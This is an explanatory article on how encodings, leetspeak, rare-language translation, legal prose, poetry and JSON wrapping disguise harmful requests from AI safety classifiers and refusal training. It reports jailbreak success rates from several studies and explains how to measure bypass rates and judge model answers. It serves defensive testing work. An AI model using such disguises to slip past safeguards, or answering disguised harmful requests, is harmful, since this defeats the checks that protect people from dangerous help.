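# Encodings, rare languages, leetspeak, legal prose and nested data formats as ways of disguising requests from AI safety classifiers

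## How safety classifiers read text, and why a change of form can mislead them

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to decline some requests, for example for help with weapons or with breaking into computers. Many also add a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text as allowed or not. People have looked for ways past these protections for as long as the chatbots have existed. An input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse is called a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks keep the meaning of a request and change only its form, to hide that meaning from a safety check. Such a change is called a disguise, or obfuscation.

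Five forms of disguise come up again and again, and they differ in what they change. An encoding replaces the characters. Leetspeak, in which digits and symbols stand in for letters, changes the spelling. Translation changes the language, and the translations that cause trouble are mostly into low-resource languages, those with little text available for training models. Legal prose changes the register, the style of language proper to a setting. Data formats such as JSON and YAML, which programs use to exchange records, change the layout. A harmless question looks like this in each of them:

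| Form | What changes | "When does the library open?" |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding (Base64) | characters | V2hlbiBkb2VzIHRoZSBsaWJyYXJ5IG9wZW4/ |
| Leetspeak | spelling | Wh3n d03s th3 l1br4ry 0p3n? |
| Low-resource language (Zulu) | language | Umtapo wezincwadi uvula nini? |
| Legal prose | register | The enquirer seeks particulars of the hour at which the said library shall admit the public. |
| Data format (JSON) | layout | {"place": "library", "query": {"event": "opening", "want": "time"}} |

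An English speaker who doesn't know Zulu and has no decoding software can read three of the five rows. A current large language model can probably read all of them. A small classifier may be able to read fewer, or may read them and still fail to connect them with anything it learned to block.

### The path of a request

A deployed system typically has three safety checks, though some products have fewer. An input classifier first scores the request, and the system blocks it if the score crosses a threshold. Otherwise, the request goes to the main model, which may decline it. If the main model answers, an output classifier checks the answer before or while the user sees it.

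The main model declines requests because of refusal training. The Indian Express described this training in May 2026. A model first learns its skills from patterns in text from across the internet, and at that stage it will explain nearly anything. The company then shows it thousands of requests it should not answer, and it learns from them to recognise other forbidden requests. The safety classifiers are separate from the main model. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes them as trained classifiers or specialised language models that developers have tuned on safety data, such as OpenAI's moderation service and the open model Llama Guard.

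Real systems don't always keep these categories separate. Many classifiers receive both the request and the answer but are instructed to judge only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage design for Anthropic's Claude, in which a probe that takes little compute reads the main model's internal activity and selects which exchanges go on to a separate classifier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the safeguards for the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, which include trained refusals, system-level classifiers and an offline layer that detects misuse after the fact.

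A disguised request has to get past every layer of safeguards to do harm, and as an Anthropic spokesperson told The Indian Express, "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." But how much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. If the input classifier and the refusal training both learned from plain English prose, a request that gets past the first is more likely than average to get past the second. The output classifier may still catch it, because the answer to a disguised request is often in plain English.

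### Tokens and labelled examples

Language models, and the classifiers that developers build from them, read text as tokens, each often a word or part of one. A tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens using a fixed list, which its makers drew up by counting which strings of characters appear most often in a large body of text. English usually dominates that text. So "library" will typically be a single token, "l1br4ry" will split into several, and the Base64 line in the table will become a string of fragments with no visible connection to books or opening hours. Zulu words also tend to break into more pieces than English ones, and those pieces appear less often in the model's training data. The legal sentence avoids this problem because nearly all its tokens are common English words, though their arrangement is unusual.

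A classifier learns how to score tokens from labelled examples. Its developers collect texts, people or a stronger model label each one safe or unsafe, and the training procedure adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels. The procedure doesn't identify which features make a text unsafe. Suppose someone wanted to block questions about library opening hours, and every unsafe example but no safe example contained both "library" and "open". A classifier could score perfectly by looking for those two words, and it would then fail to block "From what hour may one borrow books?"

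Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, showed that rewording a text can change a classifier's verdict. They gave a classifier two polite refusals to score, where a score near 1 means safe and a score below 0.5 means unsafe. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98. "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, presumably because the word "unsafe" affected the score more than the meaning of the sentence did. They then had a language model paraphrase a large set of texts and tested the results on six open classifiers from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. When a classifier was confident that the original was safe, a paraphrase changed its verdict in fewer than 1% of cases, but when it was confident that the original was unsafe, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the classifier.

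I would not lean on the exact figures.

The figures of 50%, 60% and 75% look like fractions of small counts, and a single changed verdict among many paraphrases was enough to count. The paraphrases also came from a small model that checked its own work, so some may have drifted in meaning. The direction of the effect is still informative, because the paraphrases weren't meant to deceive the classifiers. Style alone could also cause false positives, in which a classifier blocks harmless text. When the paraphrases imitated Shakespeare, pirates, melodrama or legalese, the larger Granite Guardian model reversed its verdict on about 19% of the answers it had confidently classified as safe, against 0.06% for ordinary paraphrases. All of these tests used answers, so they are only indirect evidence about requests.

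### English-centric training

A classifier is English-centric when its developers trained and tested it mostly on ordinary English prose. Most of the material available to them is of this kind. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were exclusively in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Yong and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 publications and found a growing gap between languages in safety research. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) cites the same survey as finding that even well-resourced languages other than English get minimal attention.

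Claims that safety datasets cover many languages also need checking. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited datasets that developers cite as proof of multilingual safety and found that the claims often did not hold for individual languages.

A classifier trained mainly on English can still detect some harmful text in other languages. Developers usually start from a language model that has already read some text in many languages, and part of what it then learns about harm in English carries over. How much carries over seems to depend on how much of the other language the underlying model has read. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* reports this pattern from work on the related problem of reducing bias and toxic language. The same reasoning should hold for unusual spellings and layouts, since a dataset of ordinary English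 questions will contain few requests written in Base64 or placed inside a JSON record.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why refusal training fails, and many later papers on jailbreaks use its terms.

They called the first one "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe. These aims are mostly compatible, but a user can write a prompt that makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or continuing a text in a very unlikely way. Earlier training penalised both. If that training outweighs the safety training, the model answers, even though it may have all it needs to recognise the request as harmful.

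The second cause, mismatched generalisation, is the main reason disguises of form work. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, a model learns from an enormous and varied collection of text and picks up abilities that nobody set out to teach it, such as reading Base64. Safety training uses a far narrower collection. When a request arrives in a form that only pretraining covered, the model can still answer it, but its training to refuse does not carry over.

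The paper's strongest example was Base64. Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had run on their own models. When the requests were in plain English, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to none. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 11 (34%) and Claude 12 (38%). When only the request was in Base64, the rates were 9% and zero. The researchers judged by hand whether each answer was on topic, but did not grade how useful it was.

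The results for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo are better evidence for their explanation. It gave a harmful answer to only one of the 32 Base64 requests, but 91% of the outcomes were unclear, mostly because the model could not make sense of the text, so the low count does not mean it was safer. GPT-4 had similar trouble with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places. There, 62% of the outcomes were unclear, and Wei and colleagues guessed that a later model might read it reliably. GPT-4 could read leetspeak, but it gave harmful answers to only three of 32 requests, hardly different from plain English on a sample of that size. So a disguise works only when the main model can read it and the safety training is too narrow to cover it. A more capable model can therefore be vulnerable to a disguise that its predecessor could not read.

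The models behind these results are long out of date, and developers have since trained against many kinds of jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the new model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks in general. Both claims rest on the company's own measurements, and neither includes a separate figure for requests disguised by a change of form.

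The explanation has held up better than the numbers, but it is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and adds that the reasons for particular failures are still poorly understood. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm it only indirectly because they had no access to the commercial models' training. More recently, *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, by Long, Peng and colleagues, again found that safety training often does not extend beyond the linguistic formats it covered.

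### From the main model to the classifier

Refusal training and a separate classifier can fail for different reasons. Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity. Their example was a filter built on a model that cannot decode Base64. Such a filter cannot flag a Base64 request, however good its training examples. They did not test any separate filter, but their argument is hard to dispute for a classifier that works on the raw text alone.

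A classifier may also be able to read a form of text without having been trained to flag harmful requests written in it. For example, a classifier built from a capable language model may read Zulu well even though its training examples included no Zulu sentences labelled "unsafe". In both cases a harmful request gets through, but the fixes differ. If the classifier can't read the text, the system needs a stronger classifier or software that decodes the text beforehand, whereas if it only lacks the training, it needs more varied examples. Competing objectives should matter less for a classifier than for the main model, because a classifier is trained for only one task and isn't rewarded for being helpful.

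A classifier that blocked everything that looks strange would block legitimate requests. Programmers routinely paste JSON and Base64 into chatbots, lawyers paste contracts, and Zulu speakers write in Zulu. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* had to keep refusals to 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Under a limit like that, a classifier cannot treat an unusual form as evidence of bad intent and has to work out what the text means.

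### Disguise, role play and persuasion

Many well-known jailbreaks leave the harmful request in plain English. The user asks the model to play a character without rules, claims to be an administrator, or pleads an emergency. Giarrusso and colleagues sorted both disguised and undisguised techniques into seven families by how they work: impersonation and fictional scenarios, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, conflicting goals, and poisoning of the conversation with false or harmful examples. The encoding and obfuscation family includes encodings, altered spellings, low-resource languages and requests inside JSON fields. It also includes rewording that keeps the intent, which is the closest match for legal prose.

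A classifier that reads a role-play request correctly has a fair chance of catching it, because the forbidden content is visible. The whole difficulty with a disguised request is reading it correctly.

Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students in Rome attack Minerva-7B, a small model for Italian and English, and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations, most of them in Italian. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of the seven families, with 13 successes in 139 conversations (9.4%). Impersonation reached 15.1% and persuasion 14.4%, while plain requests with no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time. A model of that size may have been unable to read many of the disguises, as GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read Base64, so the low rate does not show that disguises are a minor problem. Many conversations also mixed several techniques, so the success rates do not isolate any one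 family.

The same team tested whether the taxonomy helps detect jailbreaks. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded. GPT-5 identified 65.9% of them as jailbreak attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with the taxonomy in its instructions. The test included no harmless conversations, so it doesn't show whether the taxonomy also made GPT-5 more likely to flag those.

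### Poetry

Poetry is the best-known recent example of a change in style. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (November 2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues tested 25 models from nine providers (press reports sometimes give 31 models) on harmful requests written as poems. For 20 poems that they wrote by hand, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that get an answer judged harmful, averaged 62%.

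Their second experiment is stronger because it has a proper comparison. They had a language model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse, then sent both versions to all 25 models. The average success rate was 8% for the prose and 43% for the verse. Three of the 25 models, including the one that had written the verse, judged all the answers by majority vote, including their own. Human raters checked a sample of 600. The bar for "unsafe" was fairly low, because an answer that went along with a harmful request could count even if it was of little practical use.

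The effect varied widely between providers. Changing prompts from prose to verse raised the attack success rate from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models and from 9% to 66% for Google's, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, resisted verse slightly better than prose, so "universal" is too strong a word for the effect. The variation is encouraging for defenders because it suggests that a provider's safety work can cover a style like this.

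Bisconti and colleagues also observed that smaller models refused more often, and suggested that these models might fail to decode the metaphors. That would fit what happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Base64, but the evidence is weak. In the GPT-5 family, the hand-written poems succeeded 0%, 5% and 10% of the time from the smallest model to the largest, which amounts to zero, one and two poems. On the larger set of poems, the success rates for Google's three models were all between 65% and 67%.

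Why verse works is still uncertain, as DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) reported. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, a follow-up study of a single open model by Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), found that the model's internal activity distinguished verse from prose almost perfectly but was a much poorer guide to whether the model would refuse. No single poetic device accounted for the effect. The researchers attributed it to an accumulation of irregularities that moved the text away from the wording safety training had taught the model to react to. If they are right, teaching a safety system to spot poems would achieve little, because the model could already tell verse from prose.

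Verse also shows that form and framing are hard to separate. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), the poetry researchers attribute the effect of poems mainly to mismatched generalisation and that of stories mainly to competing objectives, but say that both probably operate together. A poem changes the register, as legal prose does, but it also suggests art and make-believe, which a contract does not. Results for verse may therefore not carry over to bureaucratic language, which a later benchmark tests alongside literary styles. They carry over even less readily to classifiers, because Bisconti and colleagues tested the models at their providers' default settings and did not examine separate filters. Their figures measure how well the models' refusals held up, not how many of the poems an input classifier would have stopped.

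## Measuring whether disguised requests get through

A percentage in a study of disguises may describe the safety classifier, the main model, or the two working together, and these numbers can differ tenfold for a single system. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 disguised harmful requests to a chatbot with an input classifier. The classifier misses 400 of them, or 40%. The main model understands 200 of those 400. It refuses or gives useless answers to 160 of the 200 and gives usable harmful answers to the other 40, which is 4% of the original 1,000.

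### Three steps to a harmful answer

The same example in probabilities, where the upright bar means "given":

success rate = P(missed) × P(understood | missed) × P(usable harmful answer | missed and understood)

= 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04

The classifier misses 40% of disguised requests, and 4% of all disguised requests succeed. The miss rate is the number needed for improving the classifier, while the success rate is the one needed for estimating how much harm the chatbot could do today. The success rate is less stable because it also depends on the main model. If the company switches to a model that understands 90% of the missed requests and gives usable answers to 40% of those, the success rate rises to 14.4% even though the classifier is unchanged. An output classifier adds a fourth factor. If it missed a quarter of the harmful answers, the original 4% would fall to 1%.

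A tester who overlooks the conditions in the formula might multiply the classifier's miss rate by the share of all disguised requests that the model understands. That product is too high if the requests the classifier misses are the most garbled ones, which the model can't read either. Testers can avoid this error by following each request through every step and recording where it stopped.

Tests often don't check whether the model understood the disguised request. A tester can measure this by sending harmless questions in the same disguise and checking the answers, or by asking the model to restate the goal of a request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), which covers ten models and seven languages, checks whether each model can identify the goal of a request. The models with weaker multilingual skills identified the fewest goals, so a low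 rate of harmful answers from them can reflect failure to understand as well as refusal.

### Success rate and conditional bypass rate

The attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get an answer judged harmful, covers all three steps at once. Testers who try each request more than once need to say so. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice of counting a request as a success if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, this chance is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90 attempts. A disguise tested with 90 attempts per request will therefore look far more dangerous than an equally effective one tested with a single attempt per request.

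Testing a classifier on its own gives its miss rate. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers AI systems that act through a physical or simulated body, calls this the bypass rate and defines it as the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes. It separately reports the false positive rate, the share of safe instructions that the guardrail wrongly stops.

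None of these rates isolates the effect of the disguise, because some requests would have got through in plain English anyway. The conditional bypass rate, a measure that one study of 79 languages also uses, leaves those requests out:

conditional bypass rate = requests handled safely in plain English but unsafely in disguise ÷ all requests handled safely in plain English

Here is an invented test of 200 harmful requests, each sent once in plain English and once in disguise:

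| | Disguised: safe | Disguised: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English: safe | 144 | 36 | 180 |
| Plain English: unsafe | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

The attack success rate is 10% in plain English (20 of 200) and 24% in disguise (48 of 200). The conditional bypass rate is 20% (36 of the 180 requests that failed in plain English). The 14-point difference between the success rates understates the effect of the disguise, which let through 36 requests that had failed in plain English but stopped 8 that had succeeded, perhaps because the model could no longer read them. The same table works for a classifier on its own if "safe" means that the classifier flagged the request.

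Chance can inflate the conditional rate. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so a plain English request that was refused once might succeed when repeated unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, 100 times each. Their strictest automated judge had found no successes with one attempt per request, but with 100 attempts it found at least one success for half the requests. A rough check by hand put that figure at 42%. A fair test therefore gives the plain requests as many attempts as the disguised ones and measures how often a plain request that failed the first time succeeds on a repeat. The disguise accounts only for the excess over that repeat rate. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score doesn't have this problem.

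### Building a test set

Testers usually start with a public benchmark of labeled requests. They then write each request in every form under test, so that any difference in the results comes from the form and not from a different mix of topics.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built the *SORRY-Bench* test set on this plan. They collected 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, with ten in each because earlier collections were uneven and had, for example, far more requests about fraud than about self-harm. They then rewrote every request in 20 ways, which added 8,800 more. They used six writing styles, such as slang, misspellings and role play, along with five persuasion techniques, four encodings or ciphers, and five languages, including French and Malayalam. Persuasion and role play are not disguises, but they are useful for comparison.

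The results show why testers should measure separately whether a model understands a disguised request. Xie and colleagues ran the variations on eight models, all now old, and counted how often each gave substantial help. For most models, encoding the request reduced that rate by 15 to 68 percentage points, because the models produced nonsense, which counted as refusal. GPT-4o, the most capable of the eight, helped more often with two of the four encodings than in plain English. Low-resource languages also had mixed effects. Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat helped less often in Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, by 20 to 58 points, while GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma helped more often, mostly by 20 to 60 points. A tester who looked only at Vicuna's scores would conclude that translating a request into Tamil makes it safer.

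SORRY-Bench contains no nested data formats or legal prose. The closest it comes to legal prose is rewording requests with technical terms, which raised the compliance rate by 8 to 19 points in all eight models. Some of its categories, such as legal advice, cover requests that many companies allow, so a tester should first drop whatever the system's own policy permits. Every request in the benchmark is unsafe, so it can't be used to measure false positives.

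Each rewritten request also has to keep its meaning. Software can decode a Base64 string and check that it matches the original exactly. Translations and legal paraphrases require judgment, and automated judges make mistakes here too. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated parts of harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish and had a language model check that each version kept its intent. Of the 300 requests they started with, 190 passed every stage, but none of the 45 about copyright did, and only 3 of the 20 about chemical or biological harm did. The checker even rejected 24 copyright requests that were still in their original English. Because this filtering changes which requests the final numbers describe, testers should report how many requests were removed from each category.

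### Harmless text in the same forms

The test set also needs harmless text in every form, to expose a classifier that blocks whatever looks strange. Some of this text should closely resemble the harmful text. In the earlier example of a classifier meant to block questions about library opening hours, "When does the library open?" could be paired with the harmless question "Did the library open a new café?" Both contain "library" and "open", so a classifier that only looks for those two words would wrongly block the second.

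The SingGuard Team at Ant Group (2026) used pairs like this on a large scale in *SingGuard-NSFA*. The team had 74 open language models write risky examples, each with a harmless partner that shared its surface features. The main test set has 29,474 risky and 33,957 harmless requests in 133 languages. Seven models voted on each label, and the team discarded any item on which fewer than four agreed. It also used separate instructions to generate the test and training items, and removed test items that nearly duplicated training ones. Without such precautions, a classifier can score well by recognising familiar wording.

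Two of the seven voting models had also checked the labels in the team's training data, so the classifier and the benchmark may share some mistakes. The benchmark covers the security of AI agents, including attempts to steal data or misuse tools, and excludes ordinary content topics such as violence and drugs. Its design is easier to reuse in a test of disguises than its items are.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, used templates to make pairs of harmful and harmless requests in 60 languages. They replaced the harmful words in a request with labelled gaps, translated the sentence around the gaps, and then filled the gaps with either harmful or harmless terms. Attack success rate alone would not show a large difference between two of the models they tested. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B both gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of the translated harmful requests,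 but GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts, while Qwen3.5-27B refused only 3.5%.

Harmless requests are difficult to label, however. When safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed a sample, they endorsed 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because a softened or fictional version still read as harmful. The measured refusal rates for harmless requests are therefore probably too high for both models, but labeling errors do not easily explain the large gap between them, since both faced the same requests. Close pairs also make up a tiny part of real traffic, so a tester who wants to estimate how many legitimate users a classifier would block also needs ordinary material, such as real configuration files, contracts, and everyday messages in Zulu.

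### How many requests are enough

A classifier that catches all 100 disguised requests in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 3%. If it misses a share p of such requests, it catches n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5%, the usual threshold in statistics, and solving for p gives the rule of three: after n trials without a miss, the true miss rate could be up to about 3/n at 95% confidence.

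| Trials without a miss | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 440 | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule is an approximation that fails for very small tests, so the first row uses the exact formula. That row matches one SORRY-Bench category, which has ten requests, and the third row matches the whole base set. A clean result for one category in one language is therefore very weak evidence. The last row applies to false positives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* worked under a limit of 0.1% on refusals in ordinary conversations. To confirm such a limit for Base64 alone, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless Base64 texts with no false positives.

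When some requests get through, the tester needs an ordinary margin of error. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, calculate that their 313 requests are enough to estimate an average score to within 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 90% confidence, in the worst case. That is precise enough to compare two strong attacks but too coarse to tell a 1% success rate from a 3% one. The conditional bypass rate has a wider margin because it counts only the requests that were handled safely in plain English.

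These calculations assume independent trials drawn from the kind of request that matters. Ten requests, each translated into ten languages, are not 100 independent trials. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection, asked for essentially the same thing. Real attackers also keep trying and learn from each failure. Even without learning, someone who makes 50 independent attempts against a system that fails 3% of the time has a 78% chance of getting through at least once.

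### Empty answers and the jailbreak tax

In 2023, researchers reported that translating harmful questions into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time. As evidence, they showed the beginning of an answer that looked dangerous. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and read the answers in full. Most were vacuous or incoherent, and the responses to the showcased question contained nothing anyone could act on. GPT-4's failure to refuse is a real defect, but the 43% figure doesn't measure how often it gave useful help.

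Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, builds this distinction into the score. A language model acting as judge decides whether an answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The benchmark rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The answer "Most libraries open in the morning" to the question about opening hours is not a refusal, so "refused" is 0. A judge might give it 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing, which become 0.25 and 0.75, and the score is 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does fluent nonsense rated lowest on both counts.

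Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, and ran two experiments to separate ability from willingness. In the first, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, so any drop in quality had to come from reduced ability. In the second, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to lower answer quality the most. They also report, only as an impression, that the loss was particularly noticeable with unusual encodings.

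Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse maths or biology, used eight jailbreaks to get around the refusals, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without the restriction − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without the restriction

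Accuracy under a jailbreak counts only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't lower it. If a model gets 90% of questions right normally and 60% under a jailbreak, the tax is a third. The highest tax in the study was 92%, for an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. Translation, the attack closest to the disguises discussed here, cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the hardest maths problems by more than 40%. Other methods barely reduced accuracy, so a jailbreak can get past a refusal without making the answers much worse.

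Souly and colleagues found that more effective jailbreaks did more damage to the answers, while Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between a jailbreak's success rate and the accuracy lost. The two studies used different jailbreaks, tasks and definitions of success, but either result is a reason to measure answer quality directly. Larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy overall. There is still reason to expect the loss from disguises to shrink, since a model that reads Swahili or Base64 fluently loses less by working in it, but tests on models from 2024 can't settle that. A tester can find out for a current model by putting maths questions into the disguise and comparing the scores with those for plain English.

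### Errors by automated judges

Large tests produce far too many answers for people to read, so researchers have software judge them. The oldest method, keyword matching, counts an answer as a success if it contains no standard phrase of refusal such as "I'm sorry". Disguises defeat this method easily. When Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into four low-resource languages and tried them on three small open models, three judges gave these success rates:

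| Judge | Successes out of 150 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 144 | 96.0% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 94 | 62.7% |
| Language model using StrongREJECT's criteria | 4 | 2.7% |

Among eight attacks, translation ranked first according to the top two judges and last according to the third. Answers from one of the models, Vicuna, explain much of the gap. In 31 of 50 cases, Vicuna neither refused nor helped but only translated the request back into English, as if someone asked in Zulu when the library opens and the chatbot replied, "When does the library open?"

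The lowest success rate is not necessarily the most accurate. Nguyen and colleagues did not check their StrongREJECT-style judge against independent human labels, and they ran it on a different model from the original. None of these judges is always stricter than the others. For an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, the preference-trained classifier classified 0% of attempts as successful and the StrongREJECT-style judge 37.3%.

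Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with people. Five labellers rated 1,361 answers, and on a scale from 0 to 1 keyword matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average. StrongREJECT's own judge overstated it by 0.01, while OpenAI's moderation service understated it by 0.16. Xie and colleagues collected 7,040 human labels, half of them for answers to their rewritten requests. They set aside 2,640 for training judges and used the other 4,400 to compare judges with people. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 100 when they agree perfectly. Keyword matching scored 37, the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 scored 39, and GPT-4o scored 79. A small Mistral model that they trained on part of the human labels scored 81. Llama 3 8B scored −51 when asked to reason step by step, because it reacted to the harmful request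 and declined to give a verdict.

When few disguised requests succeed, even a small error rate in the judge can distort the measured success rate. Suppose 4% of requests succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 5% of the failures. The measured success rate will be 0.9 × 4% + 0.05 × 96% = 8.4%, and more than half of the reported successes will be false. Repeated attempts make this worse. If the tester makes four attempts per request and counts the request as a success when any answer is flagged, a request that never succeeds still has an 18.5% chance of being counted, provided the judge's errors are independent.

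Zhou and colleagues audited 185 responses by hand and found that both of their automated judges agreed with people more closely about whether a model had refused than about whether it had given unsafe help. Results should therefore list refusals and harmful answers separately, with a third category for answers that are neither. Wei and colleagues used such a category in their Base64 tests, and it showed that GPT-3.5 Turbo had mostly failed to read the text.

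Before relying on a judge, a tester can have people who read the language label a random sample of answers for each form of disguise, then count how often the judge marks harmful answers as harmless and harmless answers as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues warn that comparing overall success rates isn't enough, because a judge and a human can produce the same percentage while labeling different answers as harmful.

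## Base64, ciphers and other encodings

Engineers devised Base64 to transport data, not to hide it. Early email could carry only plain text, so mail programs converted attachments such as pictures to Base64 before sending them and decoded them on arrival. Web pages still use it to embed images.

### How Base64 works

A computer stores each character of English text as a byte, which is a number from 0 to 255 written with eight binary digits, or bits. Base64 regroups these bits into sixes. Six bits can take 64 values, and a fixed table gives each value a printable character: A to Z for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the ten digits for 52 to 61, and + and / for the last two. Here is the whole procedure for "Hi!":

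| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Characters | H, i, ! |
| Byte values | 72, 105, 33 |
| 24 bits | 01001000 01101001 00100001 |
| The same bits in sixes | 010010 000110 100100 100001 |
| Values of the four groups | 18, 6, 36, 33 |
| Characters from the table | SGkh |

Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so the text grows by a third. "When does the library open?" has 27 characters, and its Base64 form has 36. If the last group has only one or two bytes, the encoder pads the result with equals signs.

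No output character stands for one input character. The "S" holds the first six bits of "H", and the "G" holds the last two bits of "H" together with the first four of "i". The encoding of a word therefore depends on where the word begins within its group of three:

| Text | Base64 |
|---|---|
| open | b3Blbg== |
| reopen | cmVvcGVu |
| Not open | Tm90IG9wZW4= |

These three strings don't share a pair of neighbouring characters. A keyword filter for "open" matches none of them, and a filter for "b3Blbg" matches only the first. Since a word has three possible starting positions, a filter could store three versions of every forbidden word. But a capital letter changes the string again, and a second round of encoding makes the list useless. Decoding the text and checking the result is much simpler.

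### Ciphers, reversed text and binary

Other common encodings preserve more of the original:

| Encoding | "When does the library open?" |
|---|---|
| Caesar shift of 3 | Zkhq grhv wkh oleudub rshq? |
| Reversed text | ?nepo yrarbil eht seod nehW |
| Binary (first word only) | 01010111 01101000 01100101 01101110 |

A Caesar shift moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and usually leaves spaces and punctuation alone. With a shift of 3, "open" becomes "rshq" every time it appears. There are only 25 shifts, so software can try them all. ROT13 is a Caesar shift of 13. Reversal changes only the order of the letters. Binary encoding replaces each character with its eight bits, so the text becomes about nine times as long when spaces separate the bytes.

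Anyone who knows the method can decode these encodings, whereas reading an encrypted message also requires a key, which the sender can withhold.

### Which models can read them

A language model's ability to read an encoding seems to depend on how often the encoding occurs in its training text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested this with Caesar shifts, which suit the purpose because the same procedure decodes all 25. The researchers encoded 100 sentences from a news site with every shift, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which shift they had used, and gave a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly for a shift of 1, 76% for a shift of 3 and at least half for a shift of 13, but less than 3% for every other shift, including 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were also the three most common in a large collection of web text. A shift of 1 is the obvious teaching example, Julius Caesar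 used 3, and online forums adopted 13. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of the sentences for a shift of 13 and none for any other shift.

When GPT-4 failed to decode a shift cipher, it could still return an English sentence. Given "But this time, there may also be another reason" enciphered with a shift of 8, it returned "Say what you, think and then be silent." A tester who checks only whether the output is English would wrongly count that as a correct decoding.

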